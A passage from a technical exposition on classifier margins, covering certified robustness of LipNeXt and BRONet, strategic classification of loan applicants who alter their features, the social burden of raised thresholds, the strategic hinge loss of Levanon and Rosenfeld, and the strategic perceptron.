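| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

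Both methods used extra synthetic images on the two CIFAR data sets. Size accounts for part of LipNeXt's lead on them, since it had 512 million weights and BRONet had 68 million. A smaller LipNeXt, with 256 million weights, led BRONet in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point at every radius. But LipNeXt also did better at a similar size when neither method used synthetic images, certifying 45.9% at the largest radius against BRONet's 42.5%. An older network certified 49.0% at that radius, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

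These radii are small compared with the attacks on the RobustBench leaderboard, which can change every value in an image by up to 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by the same amount moves the image a straight-line distance of about 55 times that amount. A certified radius of 36/255 therefore covers changes of up to about 0.65/255 to every value, and a radius of 108/255 covers changes of up to about 1.9/255.

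On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, LipNeXt with two billion weights certified 41.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet certified 40.7% with 86 million weights and extra synthetic images. At a radius of 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier and far smaller network. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for this radius, and its clean accuracy was 41.0%, sixteen points lower than that of the first version.

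## Loan applicants and the raised threshold

A loan applicant only tries to move from rejection to approval, whereas an attack on an image classifier can push an image from any class into any other. A lender that knows how far applicants will go can therefore classify all of them correctly even with a tiny margin, although some qualified applicants may have to spend money or effort to be approved.

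### The lender's problem

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the lender's payoff from publishing a rule f is the probability that

f(Δ(x)) = h(x),

where Δ(x) is the best response of an applicant with original features x, and h(x) is her true qualification. Approving an altered application is not an error if the applicant was qualified to begin with. Hardt and colleagues call the highest payoff that any rule can achieve the strategic maximum. The lender knows what alterations cost and has a sample of applicants with their original features and true labels.

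Their main result is an efficient algorithm that, with high probability, comes within any chosen distance ε of the strategic maximum. It requires the cost of moving from x to x′ to be separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives every possible application a price. An applicant who moves to a more expensive application pays the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. In the school admission example, going from 50 books at home to 100 means paying for 50 books.

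With such costs, an applicant who needs to change their application will choose the accepted one with the lowest c₂. If that lowest value is t and approval is a gain of 2, the applicants who get approved are those with c₁(x) > t − 2, however complicated the rule is. The simple rule "approve if c₂(x) ≥ t" approves the same people, so the lender loses nothing by publishing it instead. To choose t, the algorithm counts the errors that the condition c₁(x) > t − 2 makes on the original features in the sample. With m examples, it needs to check at most m + 1 values of t.

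The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of features. By Hardt and colleagues' bound, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within ten percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% probability, although such bounds are usually conservative. The algorithm is efficient even when h is computationally hard to learn, because the lender only has to choose a threshold on price. But if the price of an application has little to do with whether people repay, the strategic maximum is low and no rule can do well.

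Separability is a strong condition because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it makes the cost of moving between any two applications zero in at least one direction. If one applicant has a high income and large debts and another has a low income and no debts, at least one of them could take on the other's features at no cost. Straight-line distance is not separable, since it assigns a positive cost to movement in both directions. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the cost can be any metric (a symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality), even closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. They also extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

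Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Even with deliberately slightly wrong costs, the algorithm outperformed a linear SVM when there was only a little gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced this setting and found that the accuracy of a model that did not account for gaming fell from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. It also criticised the linear costs used in training, which make some moves free, and proposed a method that works with general convex costs.

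### Raising the threshold by the reach

When the rule is linear and the cost is proportional to distance, under any norm, the lender has the simpler option of raising the threshold by the distance that applicants are willing to move. Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues proposed this in *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), and Shen and colleagues prove that it works.

Suppose that the condition w·x + b ≥ 0 picks out exactly the qualified applicants when applied to their true features, and that every applicant has the same reach r. The lender publishes the rule

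approve if w·x + b ≥ r‖w‖∗,

which moves the boundary a distance r into the qualified side. There are three cases:

- If an applicant's true features give w·x + b ≥ r‖w‖∗, she already meets the published rule and stays where she is. She is qualified, and the lender approves her.
- If 0 ≤ w·x + b < r‖w‖∗, her distance to the new boundary is r − (w·x + b)/‖w‖∗, which is at most r. She moves to the boundary and gets the loan, for which she is qualified.
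- If w·x + b < 0, her distance to the new boundary is more than r. Reaching it would cost more than the loan is worth to her, so she stays where she is, and the lender correctly rejects her.

The published rule therefore classifies every applicant correctly after they respond to it. An applicant exactly on the original boundary would be indifferent between moving and staying, but with any positive margin there are no such applicants.

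The same three cases also show that, apart from such ties, the published rule approves exactly the people the original rule would have approved on their true features, whether or not the original rule was right about them. A lender whose linear rule is 90% accurate on true features can therefore keep that accuracy when applicants respond.

The required score rises by r‖w‖∗, which is also the most that an adversary with reach r could lower a score. The increase therefore depends on the norm that describes applicants' costs.

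The argument assumes that the lender already has a good rule for classifying applicants by their true features, which is harder to learn when the lender sees only altered applications. It also assumes that the lender knows r, and the protection can fail if the lender is wrong about r.

### How much margin the lender needs

The lemma puts no condition on the size of the margin. The following algebra, which is not from Shen and colleagues, shows what the margin contributes.

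Let d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ be an applicant's signed distance from the original boundary. With margin γ, qualified applicants have d ≥ γ and unqualified ones have d ≤ −γ. Suppose that the lender places its threshold at any distance s above the original boundary, so that it approves applications with d ≥ s. After applicants respond, the people who get loans are those whose true features had d ≥ s − r. (An applicant's distance from this line, rather than from the published threshold, is her strategic margin.)

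Every qualified applicant gets a loan if γ ≥ s − r, and every unqualified applicant fails to get one if −γ < s − r. Together, these conditions are

s − γ ≤ r < s + γ.

If the nearest applicants on both sides are at distance γ, as with the maximum-margin boundary, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. A lender that knows r can set s = r, and any positive γ is then enough. The thresholds that work run from just above r − γ to r + γ, so a larger margin widens the range.

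An adversary with the same reach would also push qualified applicants down, so the lender would need γ − s ≥ r as well as γ + s > r. Adding the two conditions gives γ > r, the same requirement as for the SVM, wherever the lender puts the threshold.

For the four points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the margin is 1 and the reach is 2. With s = 2, the applicant at 1 moves to 2 and gets the loan, while the applicant at −1 stays put because 3 is too far to move. The lender therefore classifies all four correctly. Against an adversary with reach 2, every threshold misclassifies two of the four points, which is no better than rejecting everyone.

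The raised threshold works only if qualified applicants are willing to alter their features too. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, consider this undesirable. A spam filter designed this way might reach its best accuracy only if legitimate senders also rewrote their email to get past it. In their own model, only agents with a negative true label respond to the classifier. If we apply that assumption to the lender, the qualified applicants stay at d ≥ γ, so s cannot be higher than γ, and keeping out the unqualified requires r < 2γ. The margin needed therefore depends on who moves and in which direction:

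| Who moves, with reach r | Best threshold | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, towards approval | s = r | Any above 0 |
| Only unqualified applicants, towards approval | s = γ | More than r/2 |
| An adversary, moving every applicant towards the wrong side | s = 0 | More than r |

### What qualified applicants pay

At the original threshold of 0, the applicant at 1 gets the loan without doing anything. At a threshold of 2, she has to spend 1 to get the same loan. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that work on strategic classification had considered only the institution's accuracy and ignored such costs. They define the social burden of a rule f as

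B(f) = the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost of reaching a point that f accepts.

The measure includes this cost whether or not the person would incur it. Milli and colleagues prefer it to a measure of people's final welfare because it does not depend on how people behave, and they doubt that real people respond optimally. They leave out unqualified people because a loan that someone cannot repay may harm that person in the long term.

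The table shows the burden on the four points when moving costs 1 per unit and the reach is 2.

| Threshold | Lender's errors | Cost of approval for the applicant at 1 | Cost of approval for the applicant at 3 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (approves −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 (rejects 1) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

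Thresholds of 1.1, 2 and 3 are equally accurate, but the burden at 3 is twenty times the burden at 1.1. A lender that wants to keep applicants' costs down would choose the lowest threshold that works, just above r − γ, although that threshold could fail if r is larger than expected. If the margin is more than half the reach, the lender can set that threshold at or below γ, and no qualified applicant has to pay anything. A large margin can therefore save applicants money even when the lender does not need it for accuracy.

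Real applicants do not usually fall into two groups with a gap between them. Milli and colleagues describe each person by the probability ℓ that someone with those features is qualified. They assume that raising ℓ costs more the further one goes, and that lowering it is free. Under these assumptions, any rule has the same accuracy and burden as some threshold τ on ℓ. Without gaming, the most accurate threshold is 0.5. With gaming, it is the highest τ that a person with ℓ = 0.5 would pay to reach, which is again the old threshold raised by the reach. If a loan is worth 1 and each 0.1 increase in ℓ costs 0.4, this threshold is 0.75. People whose true features put them between 0.5 and 0.75 must then pay to get a loan that they would have received for free if nobody gamed the rule.

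Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold that is more accurate than 0.5 under gaming also imposes a higher burden, because only thresholds above 0.5 can be more accurate and every increase in the threshold makes approval harder to get. In their abstract, they make the broader claim that any increase in the institution's utility increases the burden. This is not true of a lender whose threshold is already too high, such as 3.5 in the table, because lowering it improves accuracy and reduces the burden.

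Trained models also do not show a single trade-off between accuracy and burden. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) compared models trained on real data under various conditions and found that the burden was generally highest at intermediate accuracy and consistently lower for the most accurate models. Models with similar accuracy could impose very different burdens, so a lender that compares only accuracy may choose a model that burdens applicants more than necessary.

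### Unequal burdens in credit scoring

The burden can be larger for one group than another, and Milli and colleagues call the difference the social gap. They identify two causes. First, qualified people in one group may have features that make them look less qualified. For example, grammatical errors in a job application may suggest carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. Second, changing features may cost one group more. If two groups have the same features but every change costs one of them κ times as much, the gap equals κ − 1 times the other group's burden, so it grows whenever a higher threshold increases that burden.

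A set of 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, illustrates the first cause. A borrower counts as qualified if she did not fall 90 days or more behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 58 is a typical requirement for a loan at the best rates. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid.

When a lender raises its threshold from 58 to 68, a borrower who would repay but scores below 58 must gain ten more points than before, while one who scores above 68 needs no more. Among borrowers who would repay, Black borrowers more often have low scores, so their average cost rises more even if each point costs everyone the same. Milli and colleagues found that this gap in average cost grew with the threshold for every cost per point they tried, and grew faster when points cost more or when each point cost Black borrowers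 more than others.

These calculations use real scores but assumed costs, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. The result also depends on how one measures harm. Milli and colleagues note that if one measures applicants' final welfare instead of the burden, a gap can remain but need not widen as the threshold rises. One reason is that a person who finds approval too expensive can give up and lose only the value of the loan.

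*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that the gap in burden can still be large when qualified people in both groups are approved at the same rate. The qualified people whom the lender rejects may be just below the threshold in one group and far below it in the other.

### Lower thresholds

Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the one that is best without gaming and the one that is best with it, depending on the case. An aid organisation after a disaster, for instance, cannot afford to give much of its money to people who do not need it, but it should not make victims spend heavily to prove their need. They accept that the burden may be justified if the effort makes people better qualified, a possibility their model excludes.

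A lender that sets the highest threshold also assumes that every applicant calculates perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) studies people who respond with some error, for example because they misjudge the rule. In its setting, the most accurate rule for such a population never imposes a higher burden than the rule designed for perfect responses, and sometimes imposes a much lower burden. In simulations with one feature, the best threshold and the burden both fell as responses became noisier or as more people did not respond at all. A lender that assumes perfect gaming may therefore place a burden on applicants that does not improve its own accuracy.

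Even when applicants respond perfectly, lowering the threshold slightly may cost the lender little. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* reports that adding a mild penalty for social harm to the training objective improved outcomes for the people classified, with little or no loss of accuracy. The earlier example, with a best threshold of 0.75, suggests why. Lowering it to 0.70 adds applicants whose probability of being qualified is between 0.45 and 0.5, so approving them is only slightly worse than rejecting them. Every qualified applicant below 0.70 can also reach approval for 0.2 less, which is a fifth of what the loan is worth.

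## Why the ordinary margin fails on strategic inputs, and a replacement

The lender in the previous section already had a good rule for applicants' true features and only needed to move its threshold. A lender that has to learn the rule from past applicants, knowing their true features and who repaid, might start with an SVM. Since new applicants will alter their features, it could work out how each past applicant would have responded to a candidate rule and measure the margin on the altered features. Levanon and Rosenfeld show that this margin is nearly useless for choosing a rule, and they propose a margin that starts from the original features instead.

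### The margin on altered features

An agent that moves stops exactly at the boundary, at distance zero, so any rule that makes even one agent move has a margin of zero.

In the previous section's example, with applicants at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a reach of 2, every threshold above 1 and up to 3 classifies all four correctly. Under each of these thresholds, the applicant at 1 moves to the threshold, so the margin on altered features is zero. But the thresholds are not equally good for new applicants. A threshold of 1.1 would let an unqualified newcomer at −0.8 get a loan, while a threshold of 3 would exclude a qualified newcomer at 0.9. A threshold of 2 leaves the most room for both kinds of newcomer, but the lender cannot use the margin to choose it because the margin is the same for all these thresholds.

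The margin on altered features can also mislead when nobody in the training data moves. Suppose the training data contains only an unqualified applicant at −3 and a qualified one at 3. With a threshold of 0, neither moves and the margin is 3, the largest possible. But an unqualified newcomer at −1.5 would move to 0 and get a loan. A threshold of 2 would prevent this, although its margin on the altered features is only 1.

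The problem also arises when people want something other than approval. Someone who uses a recommendation service wants accurate predictions and may edit her profile to get them. Levanon and Rosenfeld call a data set strategically separable if some linear rule labels every agent correctly after all have responded. If the four agents want their correct labels, any threshold between −3 and 3 achieves this, but only those between −1 and 1 leave everyone in place. Levanon and Rosenfeld prove that, for any training set, the set of separating rules with a margin of zero is largest when every agent wants its correct label.

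### A flat stretch in the hinge loss

The soft-margin SVM has the same problem. Suppose the weights have length 1, so scores are distances, and everyone wants approval and has a reach of 2. Any agent with an original score from −2 up to 0 moves to the boundary. Its new score is 0, so its hinge loss is 1, whether or not it is qualified. The table compares this loss with the strategic hinge, which the next part derives.

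| Original score | Qualified: hinge on altered features | Qualified: strategic hinge | Unqualified: hinge on altered features | Unqualified: strategic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The hinge loss on altered features is flat for agents who start between −2 and 0. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* explains that a small change in the weights leaves their loss at 1, because they move to the new boundary. Their gradients are therefore zero, and the agents who respond contribute nothing to training. An unqualified agent at −1.9 incurs the same loss as one at −0.1, even though a slightly higher threshold would keep the first agent out.

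The loss jumps at a score of −2, because an agent at −2 moves and an agent just below it does not. Gradient descent cannot use a jump, and smoothing it means differentiating an approximation of the agent's choice.

### Measuring from the original features

For an input that nobody alters, the distance to the boundary is the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Levanon and Rosenfeld keep this definition but compare the labels that agents receive after responding. Let h be the classifier, z the label that the agent wants, and Δ(x, z) its best response when its original features are x. The strategic distance is

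d(x, z) = min ‖x − x′‖ subject to h(Δ(x, z)) ≠ h(Δ(x′, z)).

It is the smallest change in the agent's original features that would have led to a different outcome, given that the agent would have responded in either case. The strategic margin is this distance, with a minus sign if the agent ends up with the wrong label. For a data set it is the smallest such value. The strategic hinge is

max{0, 1 − ‖w‖ × (strategic margin)}.

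If agents do not respond at all, these definitions reduce to the ordinary margin and the ordinary hinge.

The strategic distance has a simple formula when the rule is linear and the cost depends on straight-line distance. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's model, the wanted label is worth 1 and each unit of distance costs ½, so the reach is 2. Leave out the constant b for now. An agent who wants +1 gets it if its original score is at least −2‖w‖, because it either has the label already or can reach the boundary. An agent who wants −1 gets it if its original score is at most 2‖w‖, ignoring ties. In both cases, the label after the response is the sign of

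w·x + 2z‖w‖.

The outcome therefore changes at a hyperplane parallel to the published boundary and 2 units away from it, on the side that the agent wants to avoid. An agent with true label y has a strategic margin of y(w·x + 2z‖w‖)/‖w‖, and putting this into the strategic hinge gives

max{0, 1 − y w·x − 2zy‖w‖}.

The response Δ no longer appears, so nobody has to simulate or differentiate the agent's choice during training.

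Levanon and Rosenfeld also show how this loss corrects the hinge on altered features. Inside the maximum, the strategic hinge subtracts zy‖w‖ times the part of the reach that the agent did not use. A qualified applicant with a score of −0.5 and ‖w‖ = 1 moves 0.5 to the boundary and could have moved another 1.5. The hinge on altered features gives her a loss of 1, the same as if she could only just reach the boundary. The strategic hinge also subtracts the unused 1.5, so her loss is 0.

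### What the agent wants determines the sign

The product zy is +1 if the agent wants its true label and −1 if it wants the other one. An adversary wants the wrong label, so z = −y, and the formula becomes the worst-case hinge with r = 2 from the section on bounded perturbations. An agent who always wants approval has z = 1, so the reach helps qualified agents and counts against unqualified ones. An agent who wants the correct label has z = y, so the reach always helps.

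The table gives the strategic margins of the four points for w = 1 and b = 0.

| Agents | Wanted label | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not respond | – | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Adversaries | −y | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Approval seekers | +1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Want the correct label | y | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

This rule's smallest margin is −1 against both adversaries and approval seekers. The lender can raise it to 1 against approval seekers by setting b = −2, which raises the threshold to 2 and changes their row to 3, 1, 1, 3. Against adversaries, moving the threshold in either direction lowers the margin of one of the two inner points.

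In general, let γ be the largest ordinary margin that any linear rule achieves on the data. The largest strategic margin over all w and b is then γ − 2 against adversaries, γ with approval seekers, and γ + 2 with agents who want the correct label. The last can be positive even when γ is negative, that is, when no line separates the original data. This happens whenever some rule leaves every misclassified point less than 2 from the boundary, because those agents will then move to the correct side themselves.

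### When the new loss gives a different rule

Levanon and Rosenfeld omit b from their formulas for clarity, but it makes a large difference for approval seekers. The following argument is not theirs. With z = 1 and a constant, the strategic hinge is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)}.

Define b′ = b + 2‖w‖. For any fixed w, each value of b′ corresponds to exactly one value of b. If the training objective penalises ‖w‖ but not b, replacing b with b′ turns the problem into the ordinary soft-margin SVM. The best w is therefore the SVM's w, and the best b is the SVM's constant minus 2‖w‖. So the lender can train an SVM on the original features and then raise the threshold by the reach, as in the previous section.

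*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) uses the same step for the error rate in one of its proofs. The proof starts with the best rule for unaltered features and subtracts a constant equal to the largest change in score that agents can cause. An experiment in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* is also consistent with this. On artificial data whose true boundary was not a straight line, a classifier trained with the ordinary hinge was 62.9% accurate after agents responded. Training with the strategic hinge raised accuracy to 88.4%, and the resulting rule was a shifted version of the line learned with the ordinary hinge.

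The argument fails if the classifier has no constant or if training penalises the constant along with the weights. Training must then trade off the shift against the other terms, and w may change direction to compensate.

Even when the constant is free, the direction of w with the largest margin can change, but only if agents with the same true label want different things. If they all want the same thing, z must be 1, −1, y or −y. When z is 1 or −1, the reach shifts all scores equally, and when z is y or −y, it changes every margin by the same amount, so the direction with the largest margin stays the same. This holds for the hard margin. In soft-margin training with z = y or z = −y, the term in ‖w‖ remains and can alter the balance between examples.

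For example, if positives lie at (3, 4) and (3, −4) and a negative lies at (−3, 0), the ordinary maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line through the origin, with a margin of 3. If all three agents want approval, the best published boundary is still vertical, but 2 units further to the right. If instead the positive at (3, 4) wants the negative label and the other two want their true labels, that agent loses 2 from its margin and the others each gain 2. A vertical boundary can still achieve a strategic margin of 3, but turning w by 30 degrees towards the agent at (3, 4) raises it to about 3.6. No constant shift of the boundary can produce this improvement, because the two positives need shifts in opposite directions.

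Another disadvantage of the strategic hinge is that it is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a solution that is not the best one. For example, suppose the only training point is a positive at 1 that wants approval, and the classifier has weight w and no constant term. The loss is zero at w = 1, where the agent is on the accepted side, and also at w = −1, where the agent is 1 unit from the boundary and can cross it. At w = 0, halfway between them, the loss is 1, but a convex function would be at most zero there.

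Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity for approval seekers by adding a penalty equal to the reach times the norm of w, multiplied by a coefficient that is at least the share of positives in the data. For a single known cost and a free constant, substituting b′ also gives a convex problem, without an extra penalty. Neither remedy can be used in this form when agents want different outcomes.

### When movement improves accuracy

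Levanon and Rosenfeld call a learning task incentive-aligned if some rule makes no more errors after agents respond than the best rule makes on unaltered features. Read literally, this includes loan applicants with a known reach, because raising the threshold exactly matches the accuracy of the best linear rule. But agents who want the correct label can often improve on that accuracy, which applicants seeking approval cannot do.

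To study this, Levanon and Rosenfeld consider agents who want the correct label but may be mistaken about what it is. Each agent believes in a label that is wrong with probability ε, independently of its features. An agent within 2 of the boundary, on either side, always ends up with the label it believes in. One that is further away keeps the label it started with. The error rate after the response is therefore

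ε × (share of agents within reach) + (share out of reach and misclassified).

Strategic behaviour helps if the error rate with movement is below that of the best rule without movement. Suppose the best rule without movement has an error rate of 20%, and agents' own beliefs are wrong 10% of the time (ε = 10%). If 60% of agents are within reach of a rule, and another 2% are out of reach and misclassified, the rule's error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 2% = 8%. This is better for the system than 20%, and better for the agents than relying on their own beliefs. In general, the predictions are more accurate than the agents' beliefs when the error rate among agents out of reach is below ε. Here it is 2/40, or 5%.

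Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this with four clusters of equal size. The two inner clusters had opposite labels and overlapped heavily. The two outer clusters were far from the boundary, and 5% of their points had the less common label. Incentives were aligned over a wide range of ε. For a boundary midway between the inner clusters, the formula implies that movement helps until ε reaches about 34%, the share of inner points that this boundary misclassifies when nobody moves. It also implies that agents with ε below about 5% would do better to trust themselves, and the experiment found the same at the lowest values of ε.

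### A guarantee on new data

Strategic agents alter their inputs, but their original features still come from the same distribution as the training data. The strategic hinge depends only on those features and the wanted label, so standard proof methods apply to it.

Let R be the length of the longest input and m the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, Levanon and Rosenfeld bound the error after agents respond by

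average strategic hinge + A‖w‖/√m + (1 + 2ρ‖w‖)√(2 log(4‖w‖/δ)/m),

where the average is over the training data and A and ρ depend on the agents:

| Agents | A | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Do not respond (the ordinary bound) | 4R | R |
| Any wants and any response in the model | 8R | 2R |
| Approval seekers or adversaries | 4R | R + 2 |
| Want the correct label, mistaken with probability ε | 4R | R − 2 + 4ε |

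When the data are strategically separable, the length of the shortest w that gives zero loss is 1 divided by the strategic margin. A larger strategic margin therefore lowers the bound, just as a larger ordinary margin does for the SVM. For the four points, this length is 1 with approval seekers and 1/3 with agents who want the correct label. Against adversaries of reach 2, no w gives zero loss.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld found an error in the proof for the specific cases. The proof measures how well the available rules can fit random labels, and it treats the contribution of the reach as zero on average. But the rule that fits best has a large ‖w‖ when the random labels make the reach useful and a ‖w‖ of zero when they do not, so the contribution is positive. Their corrected bound for approval seekers with reach r is

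average strategic hinge + [B(4R + r) + 3√(log(1/δ))]/√m,

where B is an upper limit on the length of w. The correction is small if the reach is short compared with the inputs. With R = 10 and r = 2, it raises the first term in the bracket from 40B to 42B.

### Tests with simulated agents

Levanon and Rosenfeld compared the strategic hinge with the ordinary hinge and the hinge on altered features. They used artificial data with two features and two clusters, 50 training points and 2,500 test points, and averaged results over 30 random splits. The agents were approval seekers, adversaries, or agents who knew their correct label and wanted to receive it.

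In the easy environments, the cluster centres were 11 units apart for approval seekers and adversaries, and 20 units apart for agents who wanted the correct label. Both the strategic hinge and the hinge on altered features came close to the best possible accuracy with all the training data, but the strategic hinge was consistently more accurate with fewer examples. In the hard environment, approval seekers came from clusters only 4.5 units apart, and the hinge on altered features did not reach the best accuracy even with all the data. Its training accuracy was also low, which points to a failure of optimisation rather than overfitting.

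These results support the case against computing the hinge loss on altered features, but they do not show that a new loss is needed for approval seekers. Levanon and Rosenfeld did not test an SVM with a raised threshold, but they plotted the accuracy of an ordinary SVM on unaltered data. That accuracy is a lower limit on what a classifier could achieve when agents respond if they want the correct label, and an upper limit if they are approval seekers or adversaries. With approval seekers, raising that SVM's threshold by the reach would attain the upper limit exactly.

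A second experiment used real preferences and a user response with no simple formula. The data came from a coat-shopping study in which 290 users each rated 40 of 300 coats. The system uses the features of a user and a coat to predict whether the user will like the coat. Before asking for predictions, a simulated user checks how well the system predicts her opinion of n coats she already knows. She then edits her profile to improve those predictions, with a penalty equal to half the squared distance between her old and new profiles. In effect, she trains a small classifier with her profile as its weights.

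Levanon and Rosenfeld made the system manageable to train by assuming that users minimise a squared error. The edited profile is then a linear function of the original, so finding the strategic distance becomes a problem with one linear constraint, which they solved approximately. They then tested the system on users who minimised a squared, hinge or logistic loss.

Training with the strategic hinge gave clearly higher accuracy than training with the ordinary hinge, even with only four known coats per user. For users with the squared loss, the improvement was 5.7% with 12 coats and 6.4% with 24. For the other two types of user, it was 3.8% with 12 coats and hardly grew after that. The difference suggests that part of the gain depends on modelling users correctly. The edits also helped the classifier trained with the ordinary hinge, so users and the system had aligned interests even without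 a special loss.

The coats and ratings were real, but nobody edited a profile. The simulated users knew the system's weights and calculated the best edit for their chosen loss. Real shoppers would probably make cruder changes, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain if they did.

### What the system has to know

The simple formula requires a linear rule, a known reach shared by all agents, and costs that depend on straight-line distance. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend it to other norms by replacing 2‖w‖ with the reach times the dual norm of w. The general definition of the strategic hinge does not require these conditions, but it can be too hard to compute. This is the case in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, where agents know only a set of possible rules, so the paper adapts the simple formula by replacing 2‖w‖ with a separate shift for each agent.

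Training also requires knowing what each agent in the data wanted. Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest collecting this information in the same way as true labels, for example by asking users. There is nothing to collect for approval seekers, whose z is always 1, or for adversaries, whose z is always −y. The information is necessary when people with the same true label want different things, which is also when a raised threshold cannot replace the strategic hinge.

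## Online lending, where a margin reduces manipulation

Training with the strategic hinge requires applicants' true features, but a lender that has always published its rules may have only altered ones. It can still learn from these if it knows the applicants' reach, because it also knows which rule each applicant was responding to. The margin then affects how many mistakes the lender makes while learning and whether applicants have any reason to alter their features.

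### Applicants who arrive one at a time

In the online version of the problem, the same four steps repeat for each applicant:

1. The lender publishes a linear rule.
2. The applicant sees the rule and submits her features, altered if that is worth the cost.
3. The lender applies the rule to the submitted features.
4. The lender learns whether she was really qualified and may change the rule for the next applicant.

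Applicants can arrive in any order, and the lender wants a finite limit on its total mistakes however many arrive. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the lender cannot get a representative sample of true features by rejecting everyone for a while, because later applicants may be quite different from the early ones. A small change to the rule can also cause a large change in behaviour, because it can bring the boundary just within an applicant's reach.

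For now, we assume that some boundary separates the true features with margin γ and that all applicants have the same reach r, which the lender knows.

### Why the ordinary perceptron fails

The perceptron starts with w = 0. After each mistake, it adds the features of a wrongly rejected applicant to w or subtracts those of a wrongly approved one. If no applicants alter their features and a boundary through the origin separates the two classes with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest input.

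Ahmadi and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when applicants respond to the rule. In their example, the reach is 0.5. Unqualified applicant A is at (−1, 0), qualified applicant B is at (0, −1), and unqualified applicant C is at (−0.5, −1). A arrives first, then B and C take turns.

- With w = 0, the perceptron wrongly approves A. It subtracts A's features, which gives w = (1, 0), so the rule now approves anyone whose first feature is at least zero.
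- B gets approval without moving. C raises her first feature by 0.5 and also gets approval, so the perceptron subtracts her submitted features, (0, −1), which gives w = (1, 1).
- B is now about 0.71 from the boundary, which is too far to move, and the perceptron wrongly rejects her. It adds (0, −1), which returns w to (1, 0), and the last two steps repeat forever.

C's altered application is identical to B's honest one, so the perceptron keeps subtracting and adding the same vector. Yet a rule with w = (1, 0.5) would classify all three correctly. B would move about 0.45 to the boundary, and A and C would be too far to reach it.

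Adding a constant b to the perceptron does not solve the problem. In a second example with the same reach, only one feature matters. Two unqualified applicants are at −1 and 0.5, and a qualified one is at 1. The perceptron alternates between a threshold of 1, which the applicant at 0.5 can reach, and a rule that rejects everyone. Any threshold above 1 and up to 1.5 would accept only the qualified applicant.

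### The strategic perceptron

Ahmadi and colleagues make two changes to the perceptron. The first is to raise the threshold, as in the section on loan applicants, so once w is nonzero, the rule approves applications with w·x/‖w‖ ≥ r.

The second change corrects for applicants' movement when the algorithm updates w. An applicant who lands exactly on the published boundary has probably moved there. If cost depends on straight-line distance, she moved in the direction of w, but the lender does not know how far. If she turns out to be unqualified, the algorithm assumes she moved the full distance r and shifts her features back by that amount before using them. It uses everyone else's features as submitted. Shen and colleagues call the resulting points proxy data.

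The shift may be too large, but this does no harm. Let w\* be the weights of a rule that separates the true features. As long as w·w\* is not negative, moving a point back along w cannot raise its score under w\*. An unqualified applicant's proxy is therefore at least as far on the unqualified side as her true features. A qualified applicant who moved forward along w is at least as far on the qualified side as before. The proxies are then separable with a margin of at least γ, even when the submitted applications are not separable at all. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that w·w\* never becomes negative, and the usual perceptron argument then limits the number of mistakes to

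((R + r)/γ)².

Halving the margin quadruples this bound. The reach matters much less, because Ahmadi and colleagues assume that r is at most R, so the bound is at most four times the ordinary one even if the margin is tiny compared with the reach. In the example with A, B and C, the largest margin for a boundary through the origin is about 0.24, and the bound is 44 mistakes for any order of arrival. In the order above, the strategic perceptron makes only one mistake. After that mistake, on A, it requires a first feature of at least 0.5, which B can reach and C cannot.

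The bound requires separable data, and Ahmadi and colleagues give examples in which the algorithm fails when the data are not separable. The bound also assumes that the boundary passes through the origin. If it does not, they search for a suitable origin on the line between a qualified and an unqualified applicant, but Shen and colleagues point out that this search requires knowing the margin.

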